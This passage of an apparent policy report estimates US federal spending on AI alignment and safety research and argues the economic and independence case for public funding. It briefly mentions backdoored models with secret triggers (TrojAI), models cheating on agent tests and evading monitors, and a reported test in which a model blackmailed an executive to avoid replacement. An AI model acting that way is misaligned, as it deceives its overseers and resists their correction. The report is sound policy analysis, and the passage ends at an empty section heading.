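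If the grants last three years, a common length at NSF, the federal share in FY2026 was between $2 million and $5 million. The lower figure covers the first round and subtracts the whole $5 million gift. The higher figure assumes NSF awarded the full $20 million. NSF has since archived the call, whose last deadline was in January 2024. Most of the first grants have probably ended.

The second NSF program is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University. The university's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as a way to give researchers access to the inner workings of large language models. Interpretability researchers usually need this access to read the numbers that pass between a model's layers, or to change some of them and see how the answer changes. Most commercial services return only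 the answer. The Fabric runs large open models on shared machines, and researchers elsewhere send it their experiments.

Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* reports an award of $9 million, or $1.8 million to $3 million a year if spread over three to five years. NDIF is the only program here that counts in full under the narrow measure. Because it is infrastructure, a professor at another university can use it for experiments but still needs a separate grant to pay a student to run them.

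### AI Forge

AI Forge, the newest program, is also the closest to what alignment researchers want. DARPA and NSF developed it with CAISI in response to the AI Action Plan's call for a joint program on interpretability, control and robustness, which DARPA (2026) quotes in its report on the program.

Eight leading AI companies took part in a workshop that defined the research problems, according to DARPA's request for information. Universities will do the research, and a forum of companies, universities and agencies will choose and manage the projects. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* reports that the agencies' definition of control includes groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". That aim is much closer to alignment than most federal AI research is.

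The problems for the second round go further. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, lists problems including how to verify that AI agents remain steerable when their objectives change, how to control systems that carry out research on their own, and how to check scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise. Alignment researchers call this last problem scalable oversight and have worked on it for years, because people cannot correct a system whose work they cannot judge.

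*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a Defense Department release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, puts the cost of AI Forge at $40 million. It does not give the number of years or the split between the department and NSF. Granted AI, a company that helps applicants find grants, expects projects to receive between $750,000 and $3 million for up to a year. At those sizes, $40 million would pay for between 13 and 53 projects if none of it went to running the forum.

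One year is short for university research. A doctorate takes about five years, so a professor with a one-year project may have to staff it with people already in the group. The program might therefore produce results quickly but do less to train new researchers than a standard NSF grant would.

AI Forge probably spent little or nothing on research in FY2026. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first round of applications has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the next schedule was due on 23 October. Demand seems strong, since DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to the request for information.

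If the agencies spend the $40 million over two to four years and give half of it to interpretability and control, AI Forge will add $5 million to $10 million a year to the narrow measure. The other identified programs together provide about the same amount, and the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants are running out.

### NIST, defense research and the Energy Department

NIST told NSTC that it spent $47.1 million on core AI research in FY2025 and another $8.4 million on AI within other fields, or $55.5 million in all. Congress instructed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in FY2026, which is about the same amount. Some of this work has little to do with risk. For example, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, the government's program to use AI in science, through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

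CAISI, which accounts for at most $10 million of the $55 million, is the part that clearly belongs in the wide measure. Most of its work is testing, but it has also published research on models that cheat on tests of AI agents, a form of misalignment. NIST gives no separate figure for such research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would soon answer to the White House science adviser and the national cyber director.

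NSF and NIST also fund TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland. It was one of seven AI institutes that shared $140 million in 2023, according to NSF, so its share was about $20 million, or $4 million a year over five years. TRAILS studies public trust, governance and ways to involve communities in AI design, as well as technical questions, so it counts as risk mitigation only under a broad definition.

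DARPA has a longer history in the field than NSF. Its Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to make machine learning systems produce explanations that their users could understand. Most of that work came before today's large language models. A later program, GARD, developed defenses against inputs designed to fool image recognition and other systems. DARPA then started AI Quantified, which looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and SABER, which attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. All four programs belong in the wide measure, but the case for including them in the narrow one is strong only for Explainable AI.

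IARPA's budget is classified. Its best-known project in this area was TrojAI, which began in 2019. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until it sees a secret trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign, and TrojAI developed ways to detect such models before anyone used them. NIST ran the tests that scored the research teams. The methods may help with alignment, because detecting a hidden objective that nobody planted on purpose is a similar problem.

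The Energy Department works mainly on AI misuse and security. Its nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and in 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced a tool that detects worrying conversations about nuclear topics. Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened a center for AI security research in 2023. NSTC's tables list $79.9 million for the nuclear agency's core AI research in FY2025, but do not separate work on model safety from work that uses AI to maintain weapons.

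### Announced totals and yearly spending

The table applies the counting rule to these programs. The yearly figures are estimates, except NIST's, which come from Congress's instructions for FY2026.

| Program | Measure | Announced total | Federal spending in FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Narrow | $9 million (2024) | $1.8 million to $3 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Wide; narrow at the high end only | $20 million planned, including $5 million from charity (2023) | $2 million to $5 million |
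| AI Forge | Part narrow, all wide | $40 million (2026) | Little or none |
| TRAILS institute | Wide | About $20 million (2023) | $4 million |
| CAISI | Wide | None; funded yearly | Up to $10 million |
| Other AI research at NIST | Wide at the high end only | None; funded yearly | About $45 million |
| SOLIR | Wide | $7.5 million (2026) | Little or none |
| Other DARPA programs, IARPA, Energy Department | Mostly wide | No combined figure | Not counted |

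The low end of the narrow measure is about $2 million, which counts only the Deep Inference Fabric. Adding all of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems brings the total to $8 million.

The low end of the wide measure, $18 million, includes CAISI's full $10 million. The center might have received less, but it was testing models throughout the year, so $10 million is a better guess than zero. The high end, $67 million, is certainly too high because it counts all of NIST's AI research.

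The largest omission from the narrow measure is probably the interpretability grants that NSF makes under its general machine learning programs. NSF reported $549 million of core AI research in FY2025. If 1 to 3 percent of that went to alignment and interpretability, the narrow range would become $7 million to $25 million. These percentages are guesses. A better estimate would require reading several thousand award abstracts and deciding which qualify, and careful readers would probably disagree about many of them.

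The wide measure leaves out more spending. DARPA reported $324 million of core AI research in FY2025, and if a tenth of that went to robustness and assurance, it would add $32 million to the total. Including the DARPA money and the ordinary NSF grants would bring the high end above $100 million, without counting IARPA or the Energy Department. DARPA's yearly budget documents describe its larger programs individually, so this gap would be fairly easy to reduce.

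### Alignment as a share of federal AI research

| AI research reported to NSTC | FY2024 (actual) | FY2025 (estimated) | FY2026 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | $2.24 billion | $2.36 billion | $1.83 billion |
| Crosscut | $1.67 billion | $1.83 billion | $0.99 billion |
| Total | $3.91 billion | $4.19 billion | $2.82 billion |

The FY2026 column shows the administration's request, not actual spending. NSTC published it in May 2026, four months after Congress rejected many of the proposed cuts. NSTC says that agencies tend to spend more on this research than they request. The FY2025 total is a better basis for comparison.

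The identified programs make up 0.05 to 0.2 percent of that total under the narrow measure and 0.4 to 1.6 percent under the wide one. With the allowances for missing grants, the narrow share is still below 1 percent and the wide share below 3 percent. The program spending and the total are roughly comparable because both are yearly federal research money, but their years differ by one, and the total includes a lot of medical research in which AI plays a supporting part. The shares would be nearly twice as large if the total covered only core AI research.

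In the request, the administration gave AI relative priority within a smaller budget. It proposed cutting NSF's core AI research by 25 percent, compared with 57 percent for the agency as a whole.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Energy Department is building a shared platform that connects researchers with data, computers and AI tools. On 22 July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, the pledge that Kovac reported.

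The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes research awards, funding opportunities, data sets and research facilities in its total. Some of the money covers several years, and some might have gone to similar research anyway.

The Defense Department's part is $1.5 billion, according to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*. This includes a computing project for biosecurity that would grow from $30 million in FY2026 to $150 million in FY2027. NSF plans to spend $400 million over four years on 20 automated laboratories that researchers can program remotely. The Energy Department's first-year spending will reach $434 million across 297 grants, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*. The three agencies' amounts add up to about $2.3 billion, less than half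 of what the White House announced.

The 278 grants that the Energy Department announced on the same day as the $5 billion are a small part of it. UW–Madison won five of them, worth $500,000 to $750,000 each for nine months (UW–Madison, 2026). At that size, all 278 would cost about $210 million at most. In October the department added $159 million for 12 larger projects. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes work on fusion, rare earths, particle accelerators and quantum computing, but does not mention any work on aligning the AI models involved.

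Some of the mission's plans depend on reliable AI systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reports that the Defense Department and the nuclear weapons agency will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapons components. A mistake in that work could have serious consequences, so the agencies will presumably pay for some checking of the models, but the published figures do not show how much they will spend on it.

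Genesis's $5 billion and AI Forge's $40 million are both totals announced in 2026 for an unstated number of years, so comparing them is fairer than setting the $5 billion against a single year of alignment spending. AI Forge's total is less than 1 percent of Genesis's. In yearly terms, the Energy Department's $434 million for the first year of Genesis is more than 50 times the high end of the narrow measure. Genesis has a different purpose, though. It pays for discoveries in physics, medicine and other fields, and a larger alignment budget would not replace it.

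### British, charitable and company money

The British government's AI Security Institute tests AI models, as CAISI does, but also runs a large grant program, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million), and the institute had chosen the first 60 projects, in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other companies, charities and governments have put in money or computing power.

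The Alignment Project and AI Forge are reasonably comparable because their announced totals are similar and both fund outside researchers working on closely related problems. But the American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and the British program was making awards while AI Forge was still setting up its forum, though not all of the British program's £27 million comes from British taxpayers. The institute's older grant programs, such as £8.5 million for research on AI's risks to wider society, fit the wide measure better.

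Britain's testing institute has described its budget as £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million, compared with a ceiling of $10 million for CAISI. The British figure includes research grants, unlike CAISI's, but they explain only part of the gap.

Charities have probably spent more on alignment than the identified federal programs. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call for proposals, and said more might be available if the applications were good enough. Around the same time, Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, committed $10 million to the science of AI safety. These figures are comparable with those for AI Forge and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, since all four are sums announced for research grants. Comparing them with a single year's federal spending would require dividing them by the length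 of the grants.

Company spending is the hardest to compare. Companies publish their gifts to outside researchers, such as a $10 million fund that OpenAI announced in December 2023 with help from Eric Schmidt, but most of their alignment research is internal and they do not report its cost. OpenAI made its best-known commitment to alignment in July 2023, when it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Outsiders could not convert that into dollars, and OpenAI broke up the team meant to use it less than a year later.

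As a rough illustration, a company with 50 alignment researchers who cost $1 million each would spend $50 million a year before paying for computing, which is six times the high end of the narrow federal measure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the company's research would go into making its own products behave better, and it could keep the results private. DARPA hopes AI Forge will create "viable pathways for frontier AI companies to invest" in the same problems, so company money may eventually support some of the university research.

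## The economic case for public funding

AI companies probably spend more on alignment research than the federal government does. The standard economic case for adding public money has three premises: alignment findings benefit people who did not pay for them, developers therefore fund less of this research than society would want, and public money can fill the gap at an acceptable cost. The last premise is the weakest, because public money can replace what a company would have spent anyway.

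### Who benefits from an alignment finding

Suppose researchers at one company discover how to use a model's internal workings to tell when it is concealing something. If they publish the method, every rival can use it for little more than the cost of reading the paper and adapting the code. The rivals and their customers benefit without paying the company that did the work. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit or harm from research that falls on people other than those who paid for it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of federal support for computing research, notes that an idea's value to any one buyer generally differs from its value to society.

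Alignment research also has a spillover that most research lacks. It can prevent misaligned systems from harming people who never dealt with the developer, and it benefits those people even if the developer keeps its method secret. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, for example, the patients bear much of the harm. Courts can make the developer compensate them, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so outsiders would bear most of the loss from a very large accident.

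The size of the spillover from alignment research varies a lot. Training a chatbot to stop flattering its users mainly improves that chatbot, while a reliable way to check explanations of a model's behavior would help every developer, auditor and university group. The National Academies argue that technical standards become more useful as more people adopt them, and that competitive markets often fail to produce them without public help. The same argument reasonably applies to NIST's measurement work.

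### Nelson and Arrow

The argument that firms underinvest in research goes back to two economists who worked at the RAND Corporation. Richard Nelson argued in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) that a firm often cannot profit from basic research, because the results may be useful in industries where it sells nothing. He also saw that society gains most when everyone can use a finding, while the firm that paid for it usually gains most by restricting its use, and that this conflict is hard to remove.

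Kenneth Arrow generalized the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He expected a free-enterprise economy to spend too little on research because research is risky, inventors capture only part of its value, and a finding can serve any number of users at almost no extra cost. Efficiency requires pricing such a finding near zero, which would leave the inventor with almost no revenue.

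Arrow also described a paradox in selling information. Buyers do not know what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents solve only part of the problem. In his example, a test shows that a metal resists heat. The inventor might be able to charge firms that use the metal, but could hardly charge another inventor who takes the result as a hint to test related metals. Alignment research produces many hints of this kind. A paper showing that one model cheats on its tests prompts other groups to look for cheating in theirs, which no license could cover.

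Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which is useful only as an input to other research. Of his reasons for the shortfall, risk probably matters least for today's AI companies, since he thought a large corporation with many small projects could partly insure itself. The government can spread risk on a larger scale. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) notes that the public sector pools the resources of society as a whole, so the failure of one project does not threaten it.

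Arrow concluded that "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" would have to finance research. Charities fit that description, and they have paid for a lot of alignment work. Arrow was less confident that governments would know how much to spend or get good value for it. He favored starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as evidence accumulates. That advice suits alignment, where researchers still disagree about which approaches will work.

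In *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, Garber and Romer name direct subsidies and stronger property rights as two tools the federal government can use. Stronger patents would suit alignment badly because license fees would discourage developers from adopting safety methods, especially those who care least about safety.

### A worked example

Suppose x million dollars of alignment research brings society benefits worth 100 ln(1 + x) million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is only an illustration, but it reflects diminishing returns, since the first million buys much more than the fiftieth. One more million adds about 100/(1 + x) million in benefits. Society should keep spending until the last million adds exactly a million in benefits, which happens at x = 99.

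If a developer pays for the research and keeps 20 percent of the benefit through sales and reputation, its own gain from spending another $1 million is 20/(1 + x) million dollars, where x is the amount already spent in millions. That gain falls to $1 million at x = 19, so the developer stops there, although another $1 million would have brought society almost $5 million in benefits.

The gap depends heavily on the developer's share of the value. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, and at 2 percent this developer would stop at 1. Competition can also widen the gap. If five developers each kept 4 percent, they would stop at a total of 3, because each could use the others' findings.

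The government now offers an $80 million grant, meant to raise total research spending from $19 million to $99 million. If public and private work are perfect substitutes, then with $80 million of research already funded, another $1 million would bring the developer only about $250,000. The developer therefore withdraws its own $19 million, and the total is $80 million. This displacement of private research spending by public spending is called crowding out.

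| Case ($ million) | Public | Developer | Total | Benefit to society | Benefit minus research cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 0 | 19 | 19 | 299.6 | 280.6 |
| Grant of 15, perfect substitutes | 15 | 4 | 19 | 299.6 | 280.6 |
| Grant of 80, perfect substitutes | 80 | 0 | 80 | 439.4 | 359.4 |
| Grant of 80, developer keeps spending | 80 | 19 | 99 | 460.5 | 361.5 |

The large grant is still worth making, because the $80 million taxpayers spend adds $61 million of research and leaves society about $79 million better off. The $15 million grant adds no research, because the developer cuts its own spending by the same amount. Crowding out is therefore proportionally worst for small grants in areas where companies already spend heavily. This should worry anyone designing a federal program, since existing programs spend only a few million dollars a year.

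Taxes also cost the economy more than they raise, because they discourage some work and investment. If that extra cost is 25 cents per dollar, a figure the White House budget office long used in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the best total spending falls from $99 million to $79 million. The government would pay $60 million of that if the developer kept spending its $19 million, and all of it if the developer withdrew. Crowding out would therefore cost taxpayers $19 million, but because the developer would save that amount, society would lose only the extra cost of the taxes, about $5 million.

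### Work that companies would not do

A funder can avoid crowding out private spending by paying for research that no developer would fund. If a developer kept less than 1 percent of the benefits from another line of work with the same benefits to society, its first $1 million of spending would return less than $1 million. The developer would therefore spend nothing, and a grant would displace nothing. An $80 million grant there would produce $439 million in benefits, compared with the $140 million that the same grant adds in the original line of work.

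Plausible candidates for public funding include independent attempts to reproduce a company's safety results, theory that might prove useful in ten years, and shared equipment such as the National Deep Inference Fabric. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government*, a 2025 paper for the Computing Research Association, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues argue that federal efforts should focus on organizations and problems that large technology companies cannot or will not address. They are mostly professors, whose field would receive the money. They also list interpretability and alignment among the topics that need federal support, although leading companies work on both. A funder would have to look at individual projects, because a broad topic like interpretability includes some work that companies will do anyway and some that they won't.

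It is hard to know what research a company would have done without public funding. Companies asked to name neglected problems may name ones they would like someone else to pay for. AI Forge runs some risk of this because it drew its research problems from a workshop with AI companies. It could reduce the risk by asking companies to contribute money to the projects closest to their products.

Public research can also make private research more productive, which may lead companies to spend more on it. The biochemist Terence Kealey has argued that governments should stop funding science because industry and charity would pay for what society needs. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that private companies develop virtually all modern drugs but rely heavily on knowledge from publicly funded research.

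Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used shifts in defense spending across rich countries to estimate how government research funding affects private research funding. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research at companies led to 5 or 6 percent more privately funded research. The result concerns payments to companies rather than grants to universities, but it suggests that public money replacing private money dollar for dollar is closer to the worst case than to the normal one.

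### Measured returns to public research

Economists have found high returns to public research in several ways, though none of the best-known studies measured alignment research.

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied medical grants from NIH. Expert panels score the applications, and each NIH institute funds the best-ranked ones until its money runs out. Quirks in these rules gave some research areas more money than others with equally good applications. By comparing such areas, they estimated that an extra $10 million in grants led to between two and three more patents at drug and biotechnology companies, after accounting for companies cutting back their own work in response. Many of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for.

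The mechanism applies fairly well to alignment, since professors publish their findings and companies build on them. But patent counts are not a suitable measure, because researchers seldom patent alignment methods and the count would miss the main benefit, which is preventing harm. Drug companies also have an established way to turn laboratory findings into products they can sell, while an AI developer may have little reason to adopt a safety method that slows its model.

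Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied federal research appropriations since the Second World War at five agencies: the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, NIH and NSF. They used historical records to identify large funding changes that were not responses to the state of the economy, then tracked business productivity afterward. They estimated a return on nondefense research of 140 to 210 percent in a recent version of their paper and 150 to 300 percent in an earlier one. They found no clear productivity gain from defense research.

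Of these studies, theirs is closest to what Congress would do, because it follows appropriations to some of the same agencies that fund alignment research. But the productivity gains took around eight years or more to appear, and a basic finding about deception in language models might be needed sooner. The result for defense is a mild reason for caution about relying on the Pentagon, although defense research mostly aims to improve weapons rather than business productivity.

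Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) used a much simpler method. If the United States stopped all research and development for a year, it would save about 2.7 percent of GDP. It would also lose that year's growth in output per person, about 1.8 percent, and output would stay that much lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent loss of 1.8 percent is worth 36 percent of one year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a return of about $13 for each dollar spent on research and development.

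Even after allowing for delays and the other investment needed to put new ideas to use, Jones and Summers found it hard to get the return below $4 per dollar spent. Including health gains and benefits to other countries could push it above $20. These are average returns across all research, public and private. They support the view that society spends too little on research overall, but an additional dollar for alignment research could easily return much more or much less than the average.

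The benefit of alignment research is mostly a lower chance of rare and very large harm. Nobody has measured this reduction, but it is possible to calculate how large it would have to be to justify a program's cost. AI Forge's $40 million would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of one $10 billion accident by 0.4 percentage points. Whether it can do that is a matter of judgment, so the opinions of people in the field are relevant.

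### A survey of research priorities

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which areas of AI reliability and security would benefit most from more money. They divided the field into 105 areas, most of them within AI risk mitigation research, and invited 515 people, many of whom had written important papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, or about 10 percent. About half of those who described their jobs were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

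Respondents rated the importance and tractability of the areas they knew from 1 to 5. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that an additional $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

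| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
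| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for dangerous cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means very little, because most of these areas had only three or four ratings. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues also say that their list of the 15 most promising areas includes only those that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two averaged 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability.

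The broader pattern is more believable. Testing, monitoring and forecasting scored well, while traditional machine learning theory ended up near the bottom. Two areas with more ratings also scored highly. Finding capabilities that a model has but does not show in tests averaged 4.38 and 4.25, with 16 ratings on each scale. Improving evaluation methods averaged 4.14 and 4.20, with 14 or 15 ratings on each. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, though this is less impressive because they were rating the fields they work in.

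Some areas scored high on importance and low on tractability. Respondents gave access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Getting a model to reveal what it knows, a central problem in alignment, scored 4.25 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues think that such problems need larger, multiyear programs and that government is better placed than other funders to pay for them. The design of the $10 million test lowers the scores of this kind of work, so a low score is not a good reason for Congress to avoid funding it.

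The survey did not cover whether companies would do the work anyway, so it is a limited guide to public spending. Leading companies already test their models for biological and cyber dangers, so a grant for a standard test might displace some private effort. Research on detecting hidden capabilities is a better candidate for funding. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can have an incentive to understate what their models can do to meet regulatory standards, which gives them less reason to pay for better detection.

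### Companies' own reasons to pay

Critics of public funding can point out that companies profit from alignment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow AI adoption. They count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, although most industry risk management is still voluntary. Alignment research has produced at least one very profitable method. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on human judgments of its behavior, and OpenAI later used that approach to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT.

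*Should the Government Fund Scientific Research?*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, argues that a spillover alone does not prove that society gets too little of something, because a company will go ahead if its own gain covers its cost, even if others benefit for free. This is correct for a single project of fixed size. If a set of safety tests costs a developer $10 million and earns it $12 million, the developer will build them, and a subsidy would be wasted whether outsiders gain $20 million or $200 million. The argument is much less convincing when the amount of research can vary. In the worked example, the developer pays for the first 19, but nobody pays for the next 80.

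The gap between what companies spend on research and what would be best for society can be large even when companies spend a lot. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses why private research spending is so high if firms keep only about 2 percent of its value. One answer is that a small share of a huge benefit can be a lot of money. If the benefits in the worked example were ten times as large, a developer keeping 2 percent would spend 19, but the best level for society would be 999.

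Company spending helps show which research the government does not need to fund. Developers have strong reasons to fix failures that customers notice quickly, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong files, but weaker reasons to study failures that would mainly hurt third parties or might appear only in much more capable systems.

### Scarce researchers

Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that some federal research money goes to higher pay for existing scientists, because salaries make up most research spending and a country cannot quickly train more scientists. Using survey data on earnings, he found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defense. He concluded that standard estimates of what research funding achieves might be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, $10 million of funding buys about as much research as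 $6.7 million to $7.7 million would if salaries had not risen. Companies must also pay the higher salaries, which crowds out some of their own research.

The problem is probably at least as bad in alignment, a small field that competes for staff with some of the world's richest companies. Taufer and colleagues report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 41 percent in 2011 to 71 percent in 2022. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, five of the 31 respondents who favored work on anticipating dangerous capabilities said the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. More funding could bring new people into the field, or it could lead employers to pay more for the same few experts.

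The effect of public funding on alignment research depends partly on how an agency spends the money. Doctoral fellowships increase the number of researchers, but only after about five years. Grants that attract people from computer security or general machine learning work faster. When a researcher switches from making models more capable to making them controllable, alignment research benefits even if the total number of AI researchers stays the same. Higher salaries for a few well-known alignment researchers would help least, unless those researchers were about to leave the field.

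### Findings that speed up capabilities

Alignment research could also speed up the development of more capable AI. The training method behind ChatGPT made models easier to direct, but it also made them more useful and probably drew money and talent into building stronger ones. One respondent to the 2025 survey feared that research on predicting new capabilities, the top-rated area, would help developers create them.

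If every million dollars of alignment research in the worked example also speeds up dangerous capabilities enough to cause $1 million of harm, the best level of research for society falls from 99 to 49, still far above the developer's 19. The harm would have to reach $4 million per million spent for 19 to be the best level. Harm that large is possible for some projects, particularly those that make a model better at following complicated instructions, but it is much less likely for a test that detects deception.

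In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how an AI company divides its compute, the processing power used to train and run models. The model follows a single company through 18 months of very rapid progress. The company starts out using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. A regulator then tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how much service customers lose. Gan took the starting probability of catastrophe, 75 percent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His results show what follows from that scenario and are not forecasts.

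Gan ran the model with 13 different assumptions about how safety research works. In three of them, safety research also advances capabilities. In the simplest of these three, a rule that raised safety research's share of compute from 5 to 14.5 percent, at the expense of customers, still lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 59 percent. That is only about one point worse than in his main case, which has no such side effect. A regulator who knew about the side effect could have done about 5 points better, because customers lose less service when capabilities arrive sooner, which leaves room for even more safety research. In the ten cases without the side effect, a regulator who was uncertain how safety research works did less than 0.3 points worse than one who knew.

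This modestly supports funding safety research even when it has some effect on capabilities, and more strongly supports measuring that effect. An important limit of the model for public funding is that it includes only one company, which faces a fixed deadline instead of rivals. Federally funded researchers usually publish, so a finding that speeds up one developer would speed up all of them, including those that spend very little on safety.

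### Requiring companies to pay

Congress could also require developers to fund safety research themselves, which would cost taxpayers little beyond enforcement. In the worked example, a law requiring the developer to spend $99 million would produce the best result for society without any grant. The developer would be about $48 million worse off than if it had spent $19 million, and it would probably try to pass some of that cost on to its customers.

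Gan's model has no prices or taxes, so it cannot show whether a requirement would be cheaper than a grant. It does show what customers, rather than taxpayers, would give up. If the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share, that share falls from 45 to about 35 percent, the safety share rises to almost 15 percent, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early in the 18 months lowers the probability to 51 percent with the same loss of service. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their share for now but wait longer for better models.

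Whether taking compute from customers or from capability research reduces more risk per unit of service lost depends mainly on what happens when the period of rapid progress ends. If customers can immediately use all the compute that capability research no longer needs, delay loses a lot of service, and taking compute from customers is better. If they can use none of it, taking compute from capability research is better. In Gan's main case, the better source changes when customers' share of compute after that period is 63.5 percent.

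The answer also changes if capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute at the start. Gan cites financial disclosures by Anthropic, which imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. He concludes from these figures that the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes compute for free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below the threshold.

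A requirement that companies spend a minimum share of their research compute on safety would be hard to enforce. An inspector would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and a company with a quota would have a reason to count as much work as possible toward it. Current records would not help much, because Anthropic's estimate that safety received about 6 percent of its research compute rests on best-effort labels for a single week, according to Gan. He also notes that the accord six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 sets no amount of compute for safety research. Even a well-enforced quota would let each company choose its own problems and decide what to publish, and it would not train any doctoral students. Returns would also diminish. Gan assumes that doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent makes safety knowledge grow only about a fifth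 faster.

A levy on the industry would combine some advantages of both approaches. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. The industry would bear most of the cost, at least at first, and a public agency could spend the money on projects that no company would choose. Drug companies already pay fees that cover much of the cost of federal drug reviews. Congress still has to approve spending those fees each year in a spending bill, and it would probably insist on the same for AI. But a program with its own revenue would take much less money from other programs in the bill.

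## The case from independence and national security

There would be reasons for public funding even if AI companies paid for all the alignment research that society needed. The companies would still choose which findings to publish, and officials would still have to judge whether the companies' claims about their models were true. Reliable AI would also help the United States compete with China, an argument that may persuade members of Congress who do not worry about catastrophic risk.

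### Who decides what to publish

A researcher at an AI company normally needs the company's permission to publish. An unwelcome finding might concern a product the company is about to sell or a safety method it has praised to customers. The company may have a good security reason to withhold the finding, since a paper on how a model evades monitoring could help people defeat the monitor. But outsiders cannot tell whether the reason is security or commercial without seeing the finding.

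The pressure can continue after people leave. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the press reported on it.

AI companies sometimes publish embarrassing results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its own model, placed in an invented office scenario, sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Outsiders can't easily know how many findings companies hold back, because an unpublished finding usually leaves no public record.

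A federal grant gives a professor more freedom to publish. Since 1985, White House policy has been to leave the results of basic university research unrestricted unless the government classifies them. A professor with an NSF grant can therefore publish a result that embarrasses OpenAI, though she may hesitate if her students hope to work there.

Charities can also pay for research that developers do not control, so independence does not require federal money. But alignment charities rely on a few donors, some of whom have a stake in the industry. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, whose fortunes support Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. These investments are a reason to want another large funder, though they do not show that either donor has influenced a grant.

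### Expertise inside government

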